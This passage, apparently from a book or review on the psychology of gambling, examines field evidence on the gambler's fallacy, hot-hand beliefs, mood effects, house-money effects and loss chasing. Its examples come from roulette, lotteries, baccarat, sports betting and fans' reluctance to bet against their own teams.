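Sundali and Croson studied security video of one double-zero roulette table at a large casino in Reno, Nevada. In the 18 hours of footage, from July 1998, 139 gamblers bet on 904 spins. The camera pointed straight down, so an assistant told players apart by their chip colours, hands, jewellery and tattoos. The assistant could see where the chips lay but not how many were in each pile, so nobody knows whether these gamblers staked more after a streak. The casino had no screen listing earlier results.

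An earlier analysis of the same videos, which the two researchers published in 2005, found that gamblers betting on large groups of numbers, such as red or black, bet against an outcome that had come up five or six times in a row. This agrees with the laboratory finding that the gambler's fallacy grows with longer streaks. But the evidence on long streaks is limited, because only about 43 spins in 904 come right after five or more of the same colour.

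The share of bets placed against a streak can also be larger than the share of people who expect it to end. Suppose 20 people at a roulette table have just seen five reds in a row. Four think black is due and bet on it, two bet on red, and the other 14 bet on single numbers or don't bet. Two-thirds of the colour bets are then against the streak, although only a fifth of the people expect it to end.

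In the 2006 paper, Sundali and Croson turned to bets on individual numbers, which were common enough to study player by player. Many gamblers have favourites. The number 17 attracted 1,079 bets and 15 only 340. If someone always bets on 17 and it happens to come up, that player will seem to be following a hot number. To allow for this, the researchers fitted an equation for each player:

chance of betting on a number = *a*₀ + *a*₁ × hotness + *a*₂ × habit + *a*₃ × chip left on the table.

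Hotness is how often the number has come up since the player arrived, minus how often it should have. A player who has watched 38 spins should have seen 17 about once, so if it has come up three times, its hotness is 2. Habit is the share of earlier spins on which the player bet on that number. The last term accounts for the custom of leaving a winning chip in place. The dealer pays the player without moving the chip, and many players think it unlucky to move it. A negative *a*₁ indicates the gambler's fallacy, and a positive one indicates the hot-outcome belief.

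The simplest version of the equation worked for 93 players. Of these, 48 tended to avoid numbers that had come up often and 45 tended to seek them, a split that an average over the whole table would have hidden. The tendency was statistically significant for 19 of the avoiders and 20 of the seekers, when chance alone should have produced no more than about five of each.

Sundali and Croson also checked whether each player covered more numbers after a win than after a loss, as someone who believes in a hot hand might. They could classify 89 players on both habits.

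| | Avoided numbers that had come up often | Sought those numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Covered more numbers after a win | 42 | 10 |
| Covered fewer numbers after a win | 5 | 32 |

The 42 players in the first cell resemble Ayton and Fischer's students, who expected colours to reverse and their own luck to continue. The 32 in the opposite corner are harder to explain. They bet as if numbers would repeat but their own luck would run out. Sundali and Croson suggest that the first group believed they controlled their results and the second group attributed everything to luck. The researchers couldn't test this because the casino did not let them contact the gamblers.

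More mundane explanations are also possible. A player who has just won has more chips to spread around, and a number that came up recently may be the first to come to mind. For most players, the change in betting after a win was too small to be statistically significant.

The players who sought hot numbers hadn't seen nearly enough spins to detect a faulty wheel, if that was what they were looking for. Sundali and Croson cite a calculation that a gambler would need 30,195 spins of a single-zero wheel to be 90% sure of detecting a number that comes up once in 33 spins. At the pace of the Reno table, that would take about 600 hours.

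Neither habit cost these players anything, since nearly every bet on the table had the same house edge of 5.26%. The exception, a bet on 0, 00, 1, 2 and 3 together, has an edge of 7.89% and accounted for only 75 of the 22,527 bets on the video. Players may have known it was a bad bet, or they may not have noticed where to place it.

### Lottery numbers that have just won

In Maryland's daily lottery, players pick a three-digit number. *The "Gambler's Fallacy" in Lottery Play* (Clotfelter and Cook, 1991) found that the money bet on a number fell sharply after that number won and took several months to recover. *A longitudinal analysis of the hot hand and gambler’s fallacy biases* (Polin and Benisaac, 2023) puts the recovery time at about 84 days.

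A recovery this slow is some evidence against an emotional explanation. Few moods last 84 days, and most players had no money on the winning number, so its win gave them little reason to be excited or upset. A belief that the number is unlikely to win again so soon would explain the pattern more easily. But Clotfelter and Cook had only total sales, so they could not rule out that some of the drop came from people who always bet on that number, won, and stopped playing.

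In Maryland, a winning 50-cent bet paid $250, whichever number a player chose. Each number had a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, so a bet returned 25 cents on average. Avoiding the previous night's winning number did not lower that average.

Winners of New Jersey's three-digit game shared a pool of money, so each got more when fewer people had bet on the winning number. The gambler's fallacy can therefore cost bettors money if it leads them to avoid a recent winner. Suppose a state sells a million $1 tickets and divides half the money among those who chose the winning number. If an ordinary number sells 1,000 tickets and last night's winner sells 30% fewer, a winning ticket pays $500 on the ordinary number and about $714 on last night's winner.

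| | Ordinary number | Last night's winner |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets sold | 1,000 | 700 |
| Payout on a winning ticket | $500 | $714 |
| Average return on a $1 ticket | 50 cents | 71 cents |

Last night's winning number has the same chance of being drawn as any other. Players who avoid it give up an average return of 21 cents on every ticket. Someone who bought it would still lose an average of 29 cents on the dollar, and sales of that number would have to fall by more than half before it became a good bet.

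Terrell (1994), in *A Test of the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that New Jersey players avoided recent winning numbers, but less than Maryland players did. Larger payouts on those numbers may have persuaded some New Jersey players to bet on them anyway. Someone who thinks a number's chance has fallen by a fifth might still buy it if the payout has risen by half. It's also possible that the fallacy was just as common in New Jersey, but a few shrewder players bought the neglected numbers and partly offset the drop in bets.

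### Following the same lottery players for 28 weeks

To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know who bought which numbers. *Predicting Lotto Numbers* (Suetens, Galbo-Jørgensen and Tyran, 2015) uses such records for 25,807 people who played Danish Lotto online in the second half of 2005. Every Saturday, seven balls out of 36 were drawn on state television. By law, 45% of the takings went to prizes, which the winners in each category shared. The paper studies a version of the game in which players picked 8 to 31 numbers and a computer generated tickets from them.

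Just over half of the people who played at least two weeks in a row (9,094 of 17,318) never changed their bets, whatever the result of the previous draw. Habit could explain this, and so could fear of regret, since anyone who drops a number risks seeing it come up on television the next Saturday.

On average, players placed about 2% fewer bets on a number that had come up the week before. For each additional time it had come up in the five weeks before that, they bet about 1% more on it. According to the estimates for players who sometimes changed their bets, a number had to win the week before and in three of the five weeks before that to become more popular than one that had not won for six weeks. A given number has such a streak in only about 1% of weeks, so avoiding recent winners was much more common than favoring them.

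Suetens and colleagues also showed that the drop came from regular players changing their numbers, not from winners quitting. This makes the usual reading of the Maryland figures more believable. They mention that an earlier analysis of their data found the gambler's fallacy among men but not women.

Of the players who reacted significantly to past draws, 55% avoided a number after a single win and favoured it after several, compared with the 25% expected if people had chosen at random. Rabin and Vayanos's theory and Dorst's both predict this combination. However, these balls came out of an urn on live television, which leaves less room than a roulette wheel does for reasonable doubt about whether the results are random.

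The habit also cost the Danish players very little. In the three-digit example above, a 2% fall in sales would raise the average return on a ticket from 50 cents to 51.

Polin and Benisaac studied a larger record of 115 million hand-picked entries for 118 draws of Israel's Lotto in 2018. Players chose six numbers out of 37. A number's popularity was below its usual level right after it won, passed that level after four or five draws, and kept rising until the number won again. Polin and Benisaac describe the number as becoming "hot", but preferring a number because it has not won recently is also the gambler's fallacy.

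In Israel, lottery players chose a combination of six numbers slightly more often after it had won, and the effect lasted for years. This is the opposite of how players treated individual numbers. Someone can apparently avoid a number drawn last week because it seems used up, while thinking of last year's winning combination as lucky.

All these effects were small compared with people's fixed preferences for particular numbers. The number 7 was the most popular and 37 the least popular in all 118 draws. On average, 7 made up 3.5% of all choices and 37 about 2%, and no number's share changed by more than 0.23 percentage points during the year.

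Regular play does not seem to eliminate the gambler's fallacy. *Number preferences in lotteries*, a study of the Dutch lottery, found that frequent players avoided numbers that had recently won, while infrequent players favored them.

### A lottery whose players seek past winners

Kong, Granic and colleagues (2019), in *Judgment Error in Lottery Play*, compared two fixed-prize lotteries and found opposite reactions. The first is a Chinese game in which one three-digit number wins each day. Its operator publishes the total payouts, which show how popular the winning number was. Over 4,466 draws, payouts were lower when the winning number had also won recently, because fewer people had bet on it.

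The researchers estimate that the payout one day after a win was almost 30 percentage points below that number's average, and that after ten days it was still about 10 points below. They write that payouts fell by "almost 30%", but they measured the difference between two payout rates. The average rate was 49% of sales, so a drop of almost 30 points would mean the number lost more than half of its usual bets. The one-day figure is uncertain because a number wins on two consecutive days only about once in 1,000 draws. Much more evidence is available for the following weeks, and it shows a gradual recovery over about 60 draws.

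The second game, from southeast Asia, has three draws a week, each with 23 winning four-digit numbers. Bets on a number rose by about 40% just after it won and returned to normal after about 25 draws.

Kong and colleagues suspected that the number of prizes made the difference. When more numbers win each draw, players more often see a past winning number come up again, and may stop believing that a number is less likely to win soon after it has won. The researchers tested this online with 210 people, mostly British, who guessed a number from zero to nine in each of 40 rounds. One, two or three numbers won each round, so the chance that at least one winning number from the last round would win again was 10%, 38% or 71%.

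In the game with one winning number, people were 4.3 percentage points less likely to choose a number that had just won, a large drop since each number gets 10% of the choices on average. In the games with two or three winning numbers, they showed no significant avoidance. People in all three games avoided past winning numbers at first, but those who saw frequent repeats soon stopped.

So people can unlearn the gambler's fallacy, at least for one game and for a few minutes. But the experiment does not fully explain the southeast Asian lottery. It removed the avoidance of past winners without creating a general preference for them, whereas bets in the real game rose by 40%. The real players also can't have seen many repeats. Even with 23 winning numbers per draw, at least one of them wins again in the next draw only about 5% of the time, or roughly once every seven weeks. Kong and colleagues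 think that similar numbers may also catch players' attention, and they accept that the two lotteries differ in other ways, including country and draw frequency.

### Baccarat players who follow streaks

Baccarat gives much stronger evidence against the idea that gamblers usually bet on a reversal. The dealer follows fixed rules to deal two hands, called the player and the banker, neither of which belongs to a gambler. Gamblers bet on which hand will finish closer to nine. *Effects of sequential winning vs. losing on subsequent gambling behavior* (Abe, Nakai and colleagues, 2020) reports that the banker wins 45.86% of the time and the player 44.62%, with ties making up the rest. Choosing between the two hands is therefore much like choosing between red and black in roulette.

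*Baccarat gamblers follow trends rather than adhere to the gambler's fallacy* (2025) analysed 17,970,830 games played by 6,625 customers of one casino. Most bet that a streak would continue, and they did so more often as it grew longer. They also placed slightly larger bets when they followed a streak. The tendency weakened once another result had broken the streak.

The researchers argue that this last finding rules out the hot-outcome belief, which they link to useful habits such as searching for food. An animal that has found food in one place six times should probably go back there after one failure. But if the hot-outcome belief means only expecting the latest result to repeat, these bets fit it well. The gamblers may have believed in unbroken streaks without believing that one hand was generally stronger.

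Following streaks in baccarat costs very little. When the casino takes its usual 5% commission on winning banker bets, the house edge is 1.06% on the banker and 1.24% on the player. Switching from banker to player therefore adds 18 cents to the average loss on a $100 bet.

Baccarat players follow streaks while roulette players bet against them, and the difference between the games' odds probably doesn't explain this. Baccarat results are not strictly independent, because the dealer does not put used cards back, but Abe and colleagues say this has a minimal effect on the odds. A shrinking pack would also give players more reason to expect reversals than streaks.

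The way casinos display results could matter more. A baccarat table usually has a screen showing every result since the last shuffle, and many players also keep their own score. In the most common layout, a streak runs down a single column and a change of winner starts a new one. Seeing a long column may encourage players to bet that the streak will continue, and a break visibly ends it. This could explain why players stopped following a streak after a break. Barron and Leider found no significant gambler's fallacy when people saw ten results at once, so a screen might weaken the fallacy too. But their display did not make people bet on streaks continuing, so there must be some other influence.

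That influence may be the custom of the game. Baccarat is especially popular in East Asia, and new players can pick up the habit of following streaks from those around them. A general cultural difference is a less likely reason. According to Polin and Benisaac's summary of a coin-tossing experiment in *Culture and gambling fallacies* (Ji, McGeorge and colleagues, 2015), Asian students in Canada expected their luck to turn after three wrong guesses, while white students did not. Players of the Chinese three-digit lottery also avoided recent winning numbers.

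The habit also appears with dice. Fong and So watched gamblers in Macao place 1,229 bets on the dice game Cussec and found that they tended to bet on the latest outcome when it had just ended a streak, especially a long one.

### Why winners at sports betting kept winning

Winning streaks in sports betting can last longer than chance would suggest, even if the gamblers have no special skill. In *A Study on Cognitive Biases in Gambling*, a thesis that includes work published with Nigel Harvey in 2014, Xu examined 565,915 sports bets that 776 customers of an online company made in 2010. *A self-fulfilling fallacy?* (Stafford, 2014) puts the total value of these bets at around £100 million. The table shows how often people won their next bet, for the 371,306 bets made in pounds.

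| Length of streak | Won the next bet after a winning streak | Won the next bet after a losing streak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 47% |
| 2 | 57% | 40% |
| 3 | 67% | 32% |
| 4 | 72% | 27% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% |
| 6 | 76% | 23% |

At a fair roulette table, both columns would be constant. But sports gamblers can choose how likely they are to win, by betting on a strong favourite for a small profit or an outsider for a large one. The median odds were 1.11, meaning a profit of £1.11 on a £1 stake. After six wins in a row, the median fell to 0.15, and after six losses it rose to 6.00. If the odds are fair, a bet at 0.15 wins 87% of the time and a bet at 6.00 wins 14% of the time.

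A bet that is more likely to win does not necessarily have a higher expected value. At fair odds, a £10 bet with an 80% chance of winning pays a profit of £2.50, so its expected value is (0.8 × £2.50) − (0.2 × £10), which is zero. A £10 bet with a 20% chance of winning pays a profit of £40, and its expected value is also zero. A gambler who moves from the second bet to the first will have more winning streaks but make no more money on average.

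The returns support this. The 144 gamblers who had at least one streak of six wins did no better per pound staked than the other 263. Xu gives the two groups' average losses as £1.0078 and £1.0077 for every £1 staked. These figures can't be right as stated, since people who won almost half their bets would hardly lose more than they staked, but the two groups still look alike. In a separate analysis, Xu found that some people did better than others month after month, so there may be some skill in sports betting, but a streak of wins was not a sign of it.

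Xu concludes that the gamblers expected their luck to turn. Winners bet more cautiously, which made them win more often, while losers took longer odds and lost more often. Xu calls this the gambler's fallacy, although the winners' expectation is closer to a belief that luck is limited and runs out.

Demaree, Weaver and Juergensen objected in 2014 that the pattern could arise even if nobody changed their betting. If one gambler always takes bets with an 80% chance of winning, another always takes bets with a 20% chance, and both bet equally often, together they win half their bets. But the gambler who always bets on favourites has most of the wins and an even larger share of the long winning streaks, so the chance of winning is 68% after one win and 76% after two.

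Xu replied that gamblers with longer winning streaks did not choose safer odds overall. This is weak evidence, because the length of someone's best streak also depends on how many bets they place. The gamblers with six wins in a row had placed about 1,900 bets each, and the others about 350. Xu also gave stronger evidence by comparing each gambler's bets with that person's other bets. Gamblers chose safer odds as their winning streaks grew and riskier odds as their losing streaks grew, though the second pattern did not appear among those betting in dollars. So the change is probably real, but differences between people could still explain some of the rise in the table.

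Another problem with counting streaks this way is that Xu knew when each bet was settled but not when the gambler placed it. Someone who placed three bets on the same horse would win or lose all three together, and this would count as a streak even though they placed all three before knowing any result.

Gamblers may have changed their odds in response to results without expecting their luck to turn. Xu mentions that winners might choose safe bets to protect a good mood. Winners also staked more after winning, which would be strange if they expected to lose. Losers may simply have wanted their money back. Someone who has lost six equal stakes needs odds of exactly 6 to recover everything with one more bet of the same size, and the median odds after six losses were 6.00. This could be a coincidence, but it is consistent with loss chasing.

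Xu tried to reproduce the pattern in an online roulette game but did not find it. The 4,712 players had a few ordinary rounds, then nine that were secretly rigged so that they either won them all or lost them all, whatever they bet on. The odds they chose did not depend on whether they were winning or losing. They were betting pretend money for a chance to win up to £100, so they had no money of their own to protect or win back.

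### People and reasons missing from the records

These researchers could not directly observe what gamblers believed or felt. A Reno player who avoided 17 after it came up may have thought it less likely to win, or may have thought all the numbers equally likely and just picked a different one. Suetens and colleagues did not know whether the Danish players had looked at the previous results.

The people in these records also chose to gamble, and some gambled a lot. The Danish players bought an average of 29 tickets a week, twice as many as other online players. Abe and colleagues started with 27,641 baccarat players but analysed only 3,986, partly because they wanted people who had come on at least three days and placed more than 70 bets on one of them. Someone who quits after five losses because the game seems a waste of money leaves no sixth bet to study. Records of betting after long losing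 streaks therefore omit many of the people who reacted most sensibly.

Similar habits appear in people who are not gambling. Behavioral Scientist's *Does the Gambler’s Fallacy Appear in Real-World, High-Stakes Decision Making?* reports a study by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue in which asylum judges were 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse a case after granting the previous one, loan officers were 23 points more likely to refuse a loan after approving one, and baseball umpires were 0.9 points more likely to call a ball after calling a strike. These decisions fit an expectation that cases should alternate, though a judge might also alternate to avoid seeming too generous.

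Sundali and Croson suggest asking gamblers to think aloud while they play, or giving them questionnaires and then watching how they bet. Either method would need far more help from a casino than Sundali and Croson could get.

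## Records of mood, wins and losses in real betting

Betting records don't show how gamblers felt, so some researchers have studied days when an event unrelated to gambling cheered up or disappointed a whole city. If people buy more tickets on those days for a lottery whose odds never change, incidental emotion may be the reason.

### Lottery sales after surprise wins and sunny days

Otto, Fleming and Glimcher (2016), in *Unexpected but Incidental Positive Outcomes Predict Real-World Gambling*, studied daily lottery sales in New York City. They counted only games without a growing jackpot, so a ticket had the same expected value every day. The city's 6.1 million adults spent about $1.3 billion a year on these games, or roughly 58 cents per adult per day.

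Laboratory studies suggest that good news lifts people's mood more when they did not expect it. The researchers therefore measured how surprising each sports result was. For each of the city's professional teams, they kept a running estimate of its chance of winning and updated it after every game:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (result − old estimate).

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and the part in brackets is the surprise. If a team with an estimate of 60% wins, the surprise is +0.4 and the estimate rises to 64%. If it loses, the surprise is −0.6 and the estimate falls to 54%. The researchers added up each day's surprises across all the teams that played and compared the total with the next day's lottery sales. They calculated surprises in sunshine the same way, so a bright day after a cloudy week counted as a pleasant surprise, and compared these with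 sales on the same day.

The researchers developed the hypothesis on sales from 2011 and tested it on sales from 2012, which makes a chance finding less likely. Sales were about 0.3% higher when the sports surprise was one standard deviation above average, and the figure for sunshine was similar. Even large surprises changed sales by no more than about 0.5%, or less than a third of a cent per adult. The paper also reports that several unexpected wins add about $160,000 to a day's sales. This is inconsistent with the 0.5% maximum, because $160,000 is about 4.5% of an average day's sales and 0.5% is about $18,000.

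The small effect seems to depend on local events, since surprising results for teams from six other American cities did not have the same effect on New York's sales. Neither the number of local wins nor the amount of sunshine significantly predicted sales, so the surprise seems to matter more than the event. Unexpected defeats lowered sales by more than unexpected wins raised them. This fits a 2018 study of 32,000 British football fans. *Losers' and Winners' Emotions* (econlife, 2026) reports that fans in that study were 3.9 points happier than usual after a win but 7.8 points sadder after a defeat.

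But Otto, Fleming and Glimcher did not measure anyone's mood, and they point out that their results may not depend on it. Pleasant surprises release dopamine, a brain chemical that can increase risk taking, perhaps without changing how people feel. People who have just seen an improbable event may also mistakenly start to think that others, such as winning the lottery, are more likely. Sunshine after several grey days might also increase ticket sales because people have errands to run and pass more shops that sell tickets.

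### Mood in 5.2 million tweets

Otto and Eichstaedt (2018), in *Real-world unexpected outcomes predict city-level mood states and risk-taking behavior*, added a measure of mood. They used 5.2 million public Twitter posts written in 2013 by people in 27 counties around six American cities. They scored how positive each post was with a computer model trained on 2,895 Facebook posts that people had rated. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings of posts not used in training.

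People's posts were slightly more positive after local teams did better than expected and on unexpectedly sunny days, though sunshine made no visible difference in Los Angeles, where it varies little. In New York and Chicago, the two cities with lottery sales data, people bought more tickets on days when posts were more positive. When mood was one standard deviation better, sales were about 0.2% higher in New York and 0.9% higher in Chicago. In the neighbourhoods that responded most, sales rose by 1.2 cents per person in New York and 1.9 cents in Chicago on very good days (two standard deviations above average).

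Otto and Eichstaedt then estimated how much of the link between surprises and lottery sales mood could explain. In Chicago, mood accounted for about 7% of the link for sports and 18% for sunshine. In New York, it accounted for a significant part for sports but not for sunshine. The mood they measured therefore left most of the link unexplained, either because tweets are a poor measure of a city's mood, which is quite likely, or because surprises affect gambling mainly in some other way.

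City averages also don't show which people felt happier or bought more tickets. Twitter users tend to be younger and better educated than lottery players. The morning after a big win, a 25-year-old may post happily and buy no ticket, while a 60-year-old who has never used Twitter buys two. The city figures would look the same if the happier people had bought the extra tickets. As with Anna and Ben's moods, a relationship at one level may not hold at another, and only records that follow the same people can show whether those who felt happier bought more.

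The effect is the opposite of what Bennett and colleagues found in their card game, where people took slightly more risk when they felt worse than usual. It fits the idea that cheerful people think they are more likely to win. But it is only weak evidence against mood maintenance, since losing a dollar on a lottery ticket is unlikely to spoil anyone's good mood.

### Australian bettors on the day after

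Account records, which follow individual gamblers, show much larger changes after people win or lose their own bets. In *Wins, Windfalls and Willpower* (2026), Kristle Romero Cortés, Sally Gainsbury and three other researchers analysed a year of bets by nearly 25,000 customers of two Australian online betting companies. According to Edelstein's news report *Win Or Lose, Sports Bettors Keep Coming Back For More* (2026), people's stakes were 41.1% larger on days after a win. On days after a loss, their stakes did not rise in the same way, but they bet at longer odds.

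People were also 8.2% more likely to bet on the day after a win, and 6.9% more likely on the day after a loss, than after a day without betting. A second news report, *House-Money Effect In Sports Gambling Raises Risks, Study Finds*, gives 7.8% and 6.4%. The wins and losses may not have caused these increases, because most sports events take place at the weekend and someone who bets on Saturday often bets on Sunday too.

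Trying to win back a loss costs less on average at longer odds. Suppose a woman who usually bets $10 is $90 down, and the bookmaker keeps 5% of all stakes on average. She could bet $90 at even money, at an average cost of $4.50, or $10 at 9 to 1, at an average cost of 50 cents. Either bet would recover her $90 if it won. The long shot is much less likely to win, but if it loses she is $100 down instead of $180. Bookmakers often keep a larger share of bets on outsiders, so the saving may be smaller. The break-even effect predicts a preference for the long shot, but someone could also choose it after a calm calculation.

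The companies offered tools such as deposit limits and ways to block oneself from betting, but only about 13% of customers used any. After losses, people became more likely both to turn these tools on and to turn them off. Someone who sets a limit and soon removes it is changing plans, as Heimer and colleagues' traders did, though the records don't show whether distress was the cause. Some customers got automatic warnings when they passed limits they had set. They bet less often, but those who kept betting chose odds about 42% higher on average. The warnings didn't necessarily make people reckless, since the cautious customers may have stopped betting, leaving the keenest gamblers in the average.

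### Money without a win, and a good mood without money

After a win, a bettor has more money and is probably in a better mood. To separate the two, Cortés and colleagues looked at the season when Australians receive tax refunds, which give people money without a winning bet. The refunds did not lead more people to bet or to choose longer odds. They raised the average bet only among customers whom the betting companies' software had already marked as at risk.

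Tax refunds didn't raise other customers' stakes, but having more money could still explain the 41.1% rise, because winnings usually stay in the betting account while a refund goes into a bank account. A man who always stakes a fifth of his betting balance would bet $10 from a balance of $50. After winning $20, he would bet $14, or 40% more, with no change in his mood or beliefs. The refund comparison also doesn't separate the effect of money from the effect of emotion, because people look forward to refunds and enjoy getting them.

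The lottery studies help separate the effect of mood from that of winning money, because a local team's surprise win cheers people up without paying them. Large surprises raised sales by about 0.5% at most. Many New Yorkers don't care about sport, so the effect on fans must be bigger than the average. But even if only a tenth of lottery players cared and the rest did not react, those who cared would have bought only about 5% more. The comparison is rough, since buying a lottery ticket and choosing a stake are different decisions.

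So neither extra money nor general cheerfulness seems to explain most of the increase. Something about having won the bet probably matters too. It could be pride or excitement, which are integral emotions, or the mental accounting behind the house-money effect. A person who has just picked two winning football teams may also conclude that he is good at picking them, which is possible in sports betting but not in roulette.

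Other records show a similar rise in betting after wins. *Intelligence, conscientiousness and extraversion moderate the house money effect* combined a year of online horse-racing bets by over 11,000 Finnish men with their personality and intelligence tests from military service. According to PsyPost, the men wagered 45% more after a win and returned to betting about 16% sooner. The effect was weaker in men with higher intelligence scores. Xue and colleagues found the opposite pattern for the gambler's fallacy, which was slightly more common among students with higher cognitive ability, so the two habits probably have different causes.

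### Four ways to measure loss chasing

Researchers who look for loss chasing in account records have measured the stake, the odds, the time before the next bet and whether the gambler returns. These measures often give different results because a gambler can chase losses in one way but not the others.

The stake and the odds both affect how much a bettor risks. If a bet at fair odds pays a profit of *b* for each dollar staked, it wins with probability 1/(1 + *b*), and the standard deviation of the result is

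stake × √*b*.

A $10 bet at even money has a standard deviation of $10. A bettor can raise this to $20 by doubling the stake, or by keeping the stake at $10 and moving to odds of 4 to 1. A researcher who records only stakes would call the bettor who doubles the stake a chaser but miss the one who moves to longer odds, even though both have increased their risk by the same amount. Many of the Australian bettors moved to longer odds, as did the losing gamblers in Xu's records.

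Gainsbury, Heirene and colleagues, in *Socioeconomic Status and Risk-Taking in Online Gambling*, found the same pattern in another set of online sports bets. Stakes rose after wins in every social group and did not rise after losses. People did chase losses by returning to play, which they were more likely to do after losing.

Finnish horse-racing accounts seem to contradict this. Medical Xpress (2020) reports on a study of more than 9,000 people who bet online in August 2012, in which the typical bettor stayed away for longer after a losing day. Earlier studies had found that such bettors also reduced their stakes. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers make different comparisons. Bettors can be more likely to return after a losing day than after a day without betting, but less likely than after a winning day. The Australian figures of 8.2% and 6.9% fit this pattern, so the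 Finnish and Australian results may not conflict.

Studies that treat a whole day as one result can also miss the clearest cases of chasing. Suppose a man loses $10 on the first race and $20 on the second, then wins $40 at even money on the third. He has chased his losses by doubling his stake twice, but his account shows a $10 profit for the day. If he is still betting $40 the next morning, the record will look like a house-money effect.

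In faster games, researchers can follow each bet. *An empirical investigation of wagering behavior in a large sample* (2020) covered over 17 million plays by 42,669 slot-machine players over 108 days. The players raised their bets significantly more after winning streaks, and most of all after three wins in a row. But *Online Gambling of Pure Chance* (2019), which used records from websites where people bet on simple random games, found that players who changed their stakes were more likely to raise them after losing than after winning.

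One reason may be that players on such websites use doubling systems. *Understanding Gambling Behavior and Risk Attitudes Using Cryptocurrency-based Casino Blockchain Data* (2020) describes a player who used one for 172 bets. The player gave up one sequence after six losses in a row but still made a profit that day. The paper treats this betting pattern as a sign of loss chasing, which it is if chasing is measured by stake size. However, someone who returns to the same small bet after every win is probably following a rule, and could be calm while doing so.

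| Records | What researchers measured | After winning | After losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian sports bettors | Stake on the next day | 41.1% larger | No similar rise |
| Australian sports bettors | Odds on the next day | No shift reported | Longer |
| Finnish horse-racing bettors, one year | Amount wagered | 45% larger | No figure reported |
| Finnish horse-racing bettors, August 2012 | Time away | Shorter | Longer |
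| Slot-machine players | Bet after a streak | Largest rise after three wins | Smaller rise, if any |
| Players of online random games | How often they raise the stake | Less often | More often |

An average can also hide a minority who chase their losses heavily. If 5% of customers double their stakes after a loss and the other 95% cut theirs by a tenth, the average stake falls by 4.5%, and the record seems to show no chasing. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, a review of account studies, mentions a group of customers whose stakes repeatedly rose and fell sharply in a "sawtooth pattern". More people in this group than in others said they had a gambling problem.

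### Real bettors and laboratory players

Most of these gamblers raised their stakes after wins. After losses, they tended to choose longer odds or take a break, and raising the stake after a loss was common mainly in quick games of pure chance. Players in laboratory studies have often behaved differently. In the roulette experiment by Studer and colleagues, losing streaks raised students' bets and winning streaks had no reliable effect. Students studied by Verbruggen and colleagues gambled less after a win.

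The rules of the experiments explain some of this. Studer's students had to bet on every spin at the same odds, so they could take more risk only by staking more. A bettor with an online account can also bet at longer odds or stop betting. The students also started with £5 from the experimenter, while a bettor who loses £50 of wages may have less left to stake.

Timing probably matters as well. Verbruggen's students hurried into the next round after a loss. *Post-loss speeding and neurophysiological markers of action preparation and outcome processing* explains this as a way of getting past an unpleasant feeling quickly. The Finnish bettors, however, took longer to return after a losing day. Frustration could explain both if it makes people hurry in the first few seconds but puts them off gambling by the next day. But the Finnish bettors may also have waited because they had less money, or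 because they had sensibly concluded that they were not picking good horses.

Laboratory results look more like the account records when players are free to stop. *Chasing among older-aged gamblers* randomly assigned players to a game they would mostly win, mostly lose or neither. The type of game did not affect whether they chose to continue or for how many rounds, and most earlier studies with this kind of task had found the same. Random assignment is an advantage over account records, where people's results depend partly on how they bet. So losing does not make people in general keep playing, although it may for some.

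### Fans who refuse a free bet

In account records, feelings, money and beliefs usually change together, but experiments with sports fans can hold the money and the odds fixed. In *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2018) offered American college sports fans a free, real $5 bet against their own team. More than 45% turned it down.

Suppose a fan thinks her team has a 70% chance of winning its next game.

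| | Team wins (70%) | Team loses (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the free bet | $0 | $5 | $1.50 |
| Refuse it | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The bet pays a fan $5 if her team loses and costs her nothing if it wins, so refusing it violates stochastic dominance if she cares only about money. Caution and loss aversion can't explain the refusal, because she can't lose money and the $5 would even console her after a defeat. Optimism is a poor explanation too, unless she is certain that her team will win.

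The refusal makes sense if taking the bet feels disloyal. If the feeling begins as soon as she accepts, she should refuse when avoiding it is worth more than $1.50 to her. If she expects to feel disloyal only when she collects the money after a defeat, she should refuse when avoiding the feeling then is worth more than $5. Morewedge and colleagues argue that people turn down such bets because they would see accepting as an unwelcome sign of how committed they are. In line with this, fans accepted more readily when the bet paid more.

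Overconfidence did not explain people's reluctance to bet against their own candidate. In The New York Times' *Why You Should Bet Against Your Candidate*, Morewedge describes an experiment with more than 100 business students a week before the 2000 presidential election. The researchers matched each offer to the student's beliefs. A student who gave Al Gore a 75% chance could choose $10 if Gore won or $30 if George W. Bush won, so both bets were worth $7.50 by the student's own estimate. Students were still reluctant to bet against their candidate. The Journalist's Resource's *Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams* adds that the researchers found no sign of superstition or fear of what other fans might do. Fans were also quite willing to bet on an outcome that would make a rival team's supporters miserable.

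Both belief and loyalty affect how fans bet at ordinary odds. In *The Price of Identity*, Donkor, Götte and colleagues gave football fans a budget to bet on English Premier League matches. About 800 people in Kenya and 1,600 in Britain placed nearly 40,000 bets, according to Murray (2024) in *What Soccer Fans Can Teach Us About Making Irrational Decisions*. Fans bet 20% more on their own team than on neutral teams and overestimated its chances by 10% to 18%, even when they could see professional forecasts. In the researchers' model, this optimism explained 30% to 44% of the extra betting, and fans' aversion to profiting from their own team's defeat explained the rest.

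The split between false belief and loyalty depends on the model, which attributes to loyalty whatever the measured beliefs do not explain. Still, few other studies have tried to measure how much of a betting habit comes from false belief and how much from preference. UniDistance, the Swiss university of one of the researchers, says fans valued money won from their team's defeat 17% to 27% less than other winnings. Together, the two distortions cost them only about 0.5% to 2.7% of their betting budgets.

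A discount of this size cannot explain why fans refused free bets, because even at 27% off, a $5 prize would feel like $3.65, which is still better than nothing. The fans who refused must either have felt much more strongly than the average football fan or have objected to accepting the bet, whatever the prize.

Fans may also be wrong about how bad they would feel. Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues tested this in *Does it pay to bet on your favourite to win?* (2020), with 94 England supporters during the 2018 World Cup. Before each of six matches, some supporters could keep £3 or bet it at real odds. For others, a coin toss decided whether the £3 went on England or its opponent. A £3 bet on Tunisia would have paid £27. Supporters rated their happiness from 1 to 7 before and after each match.

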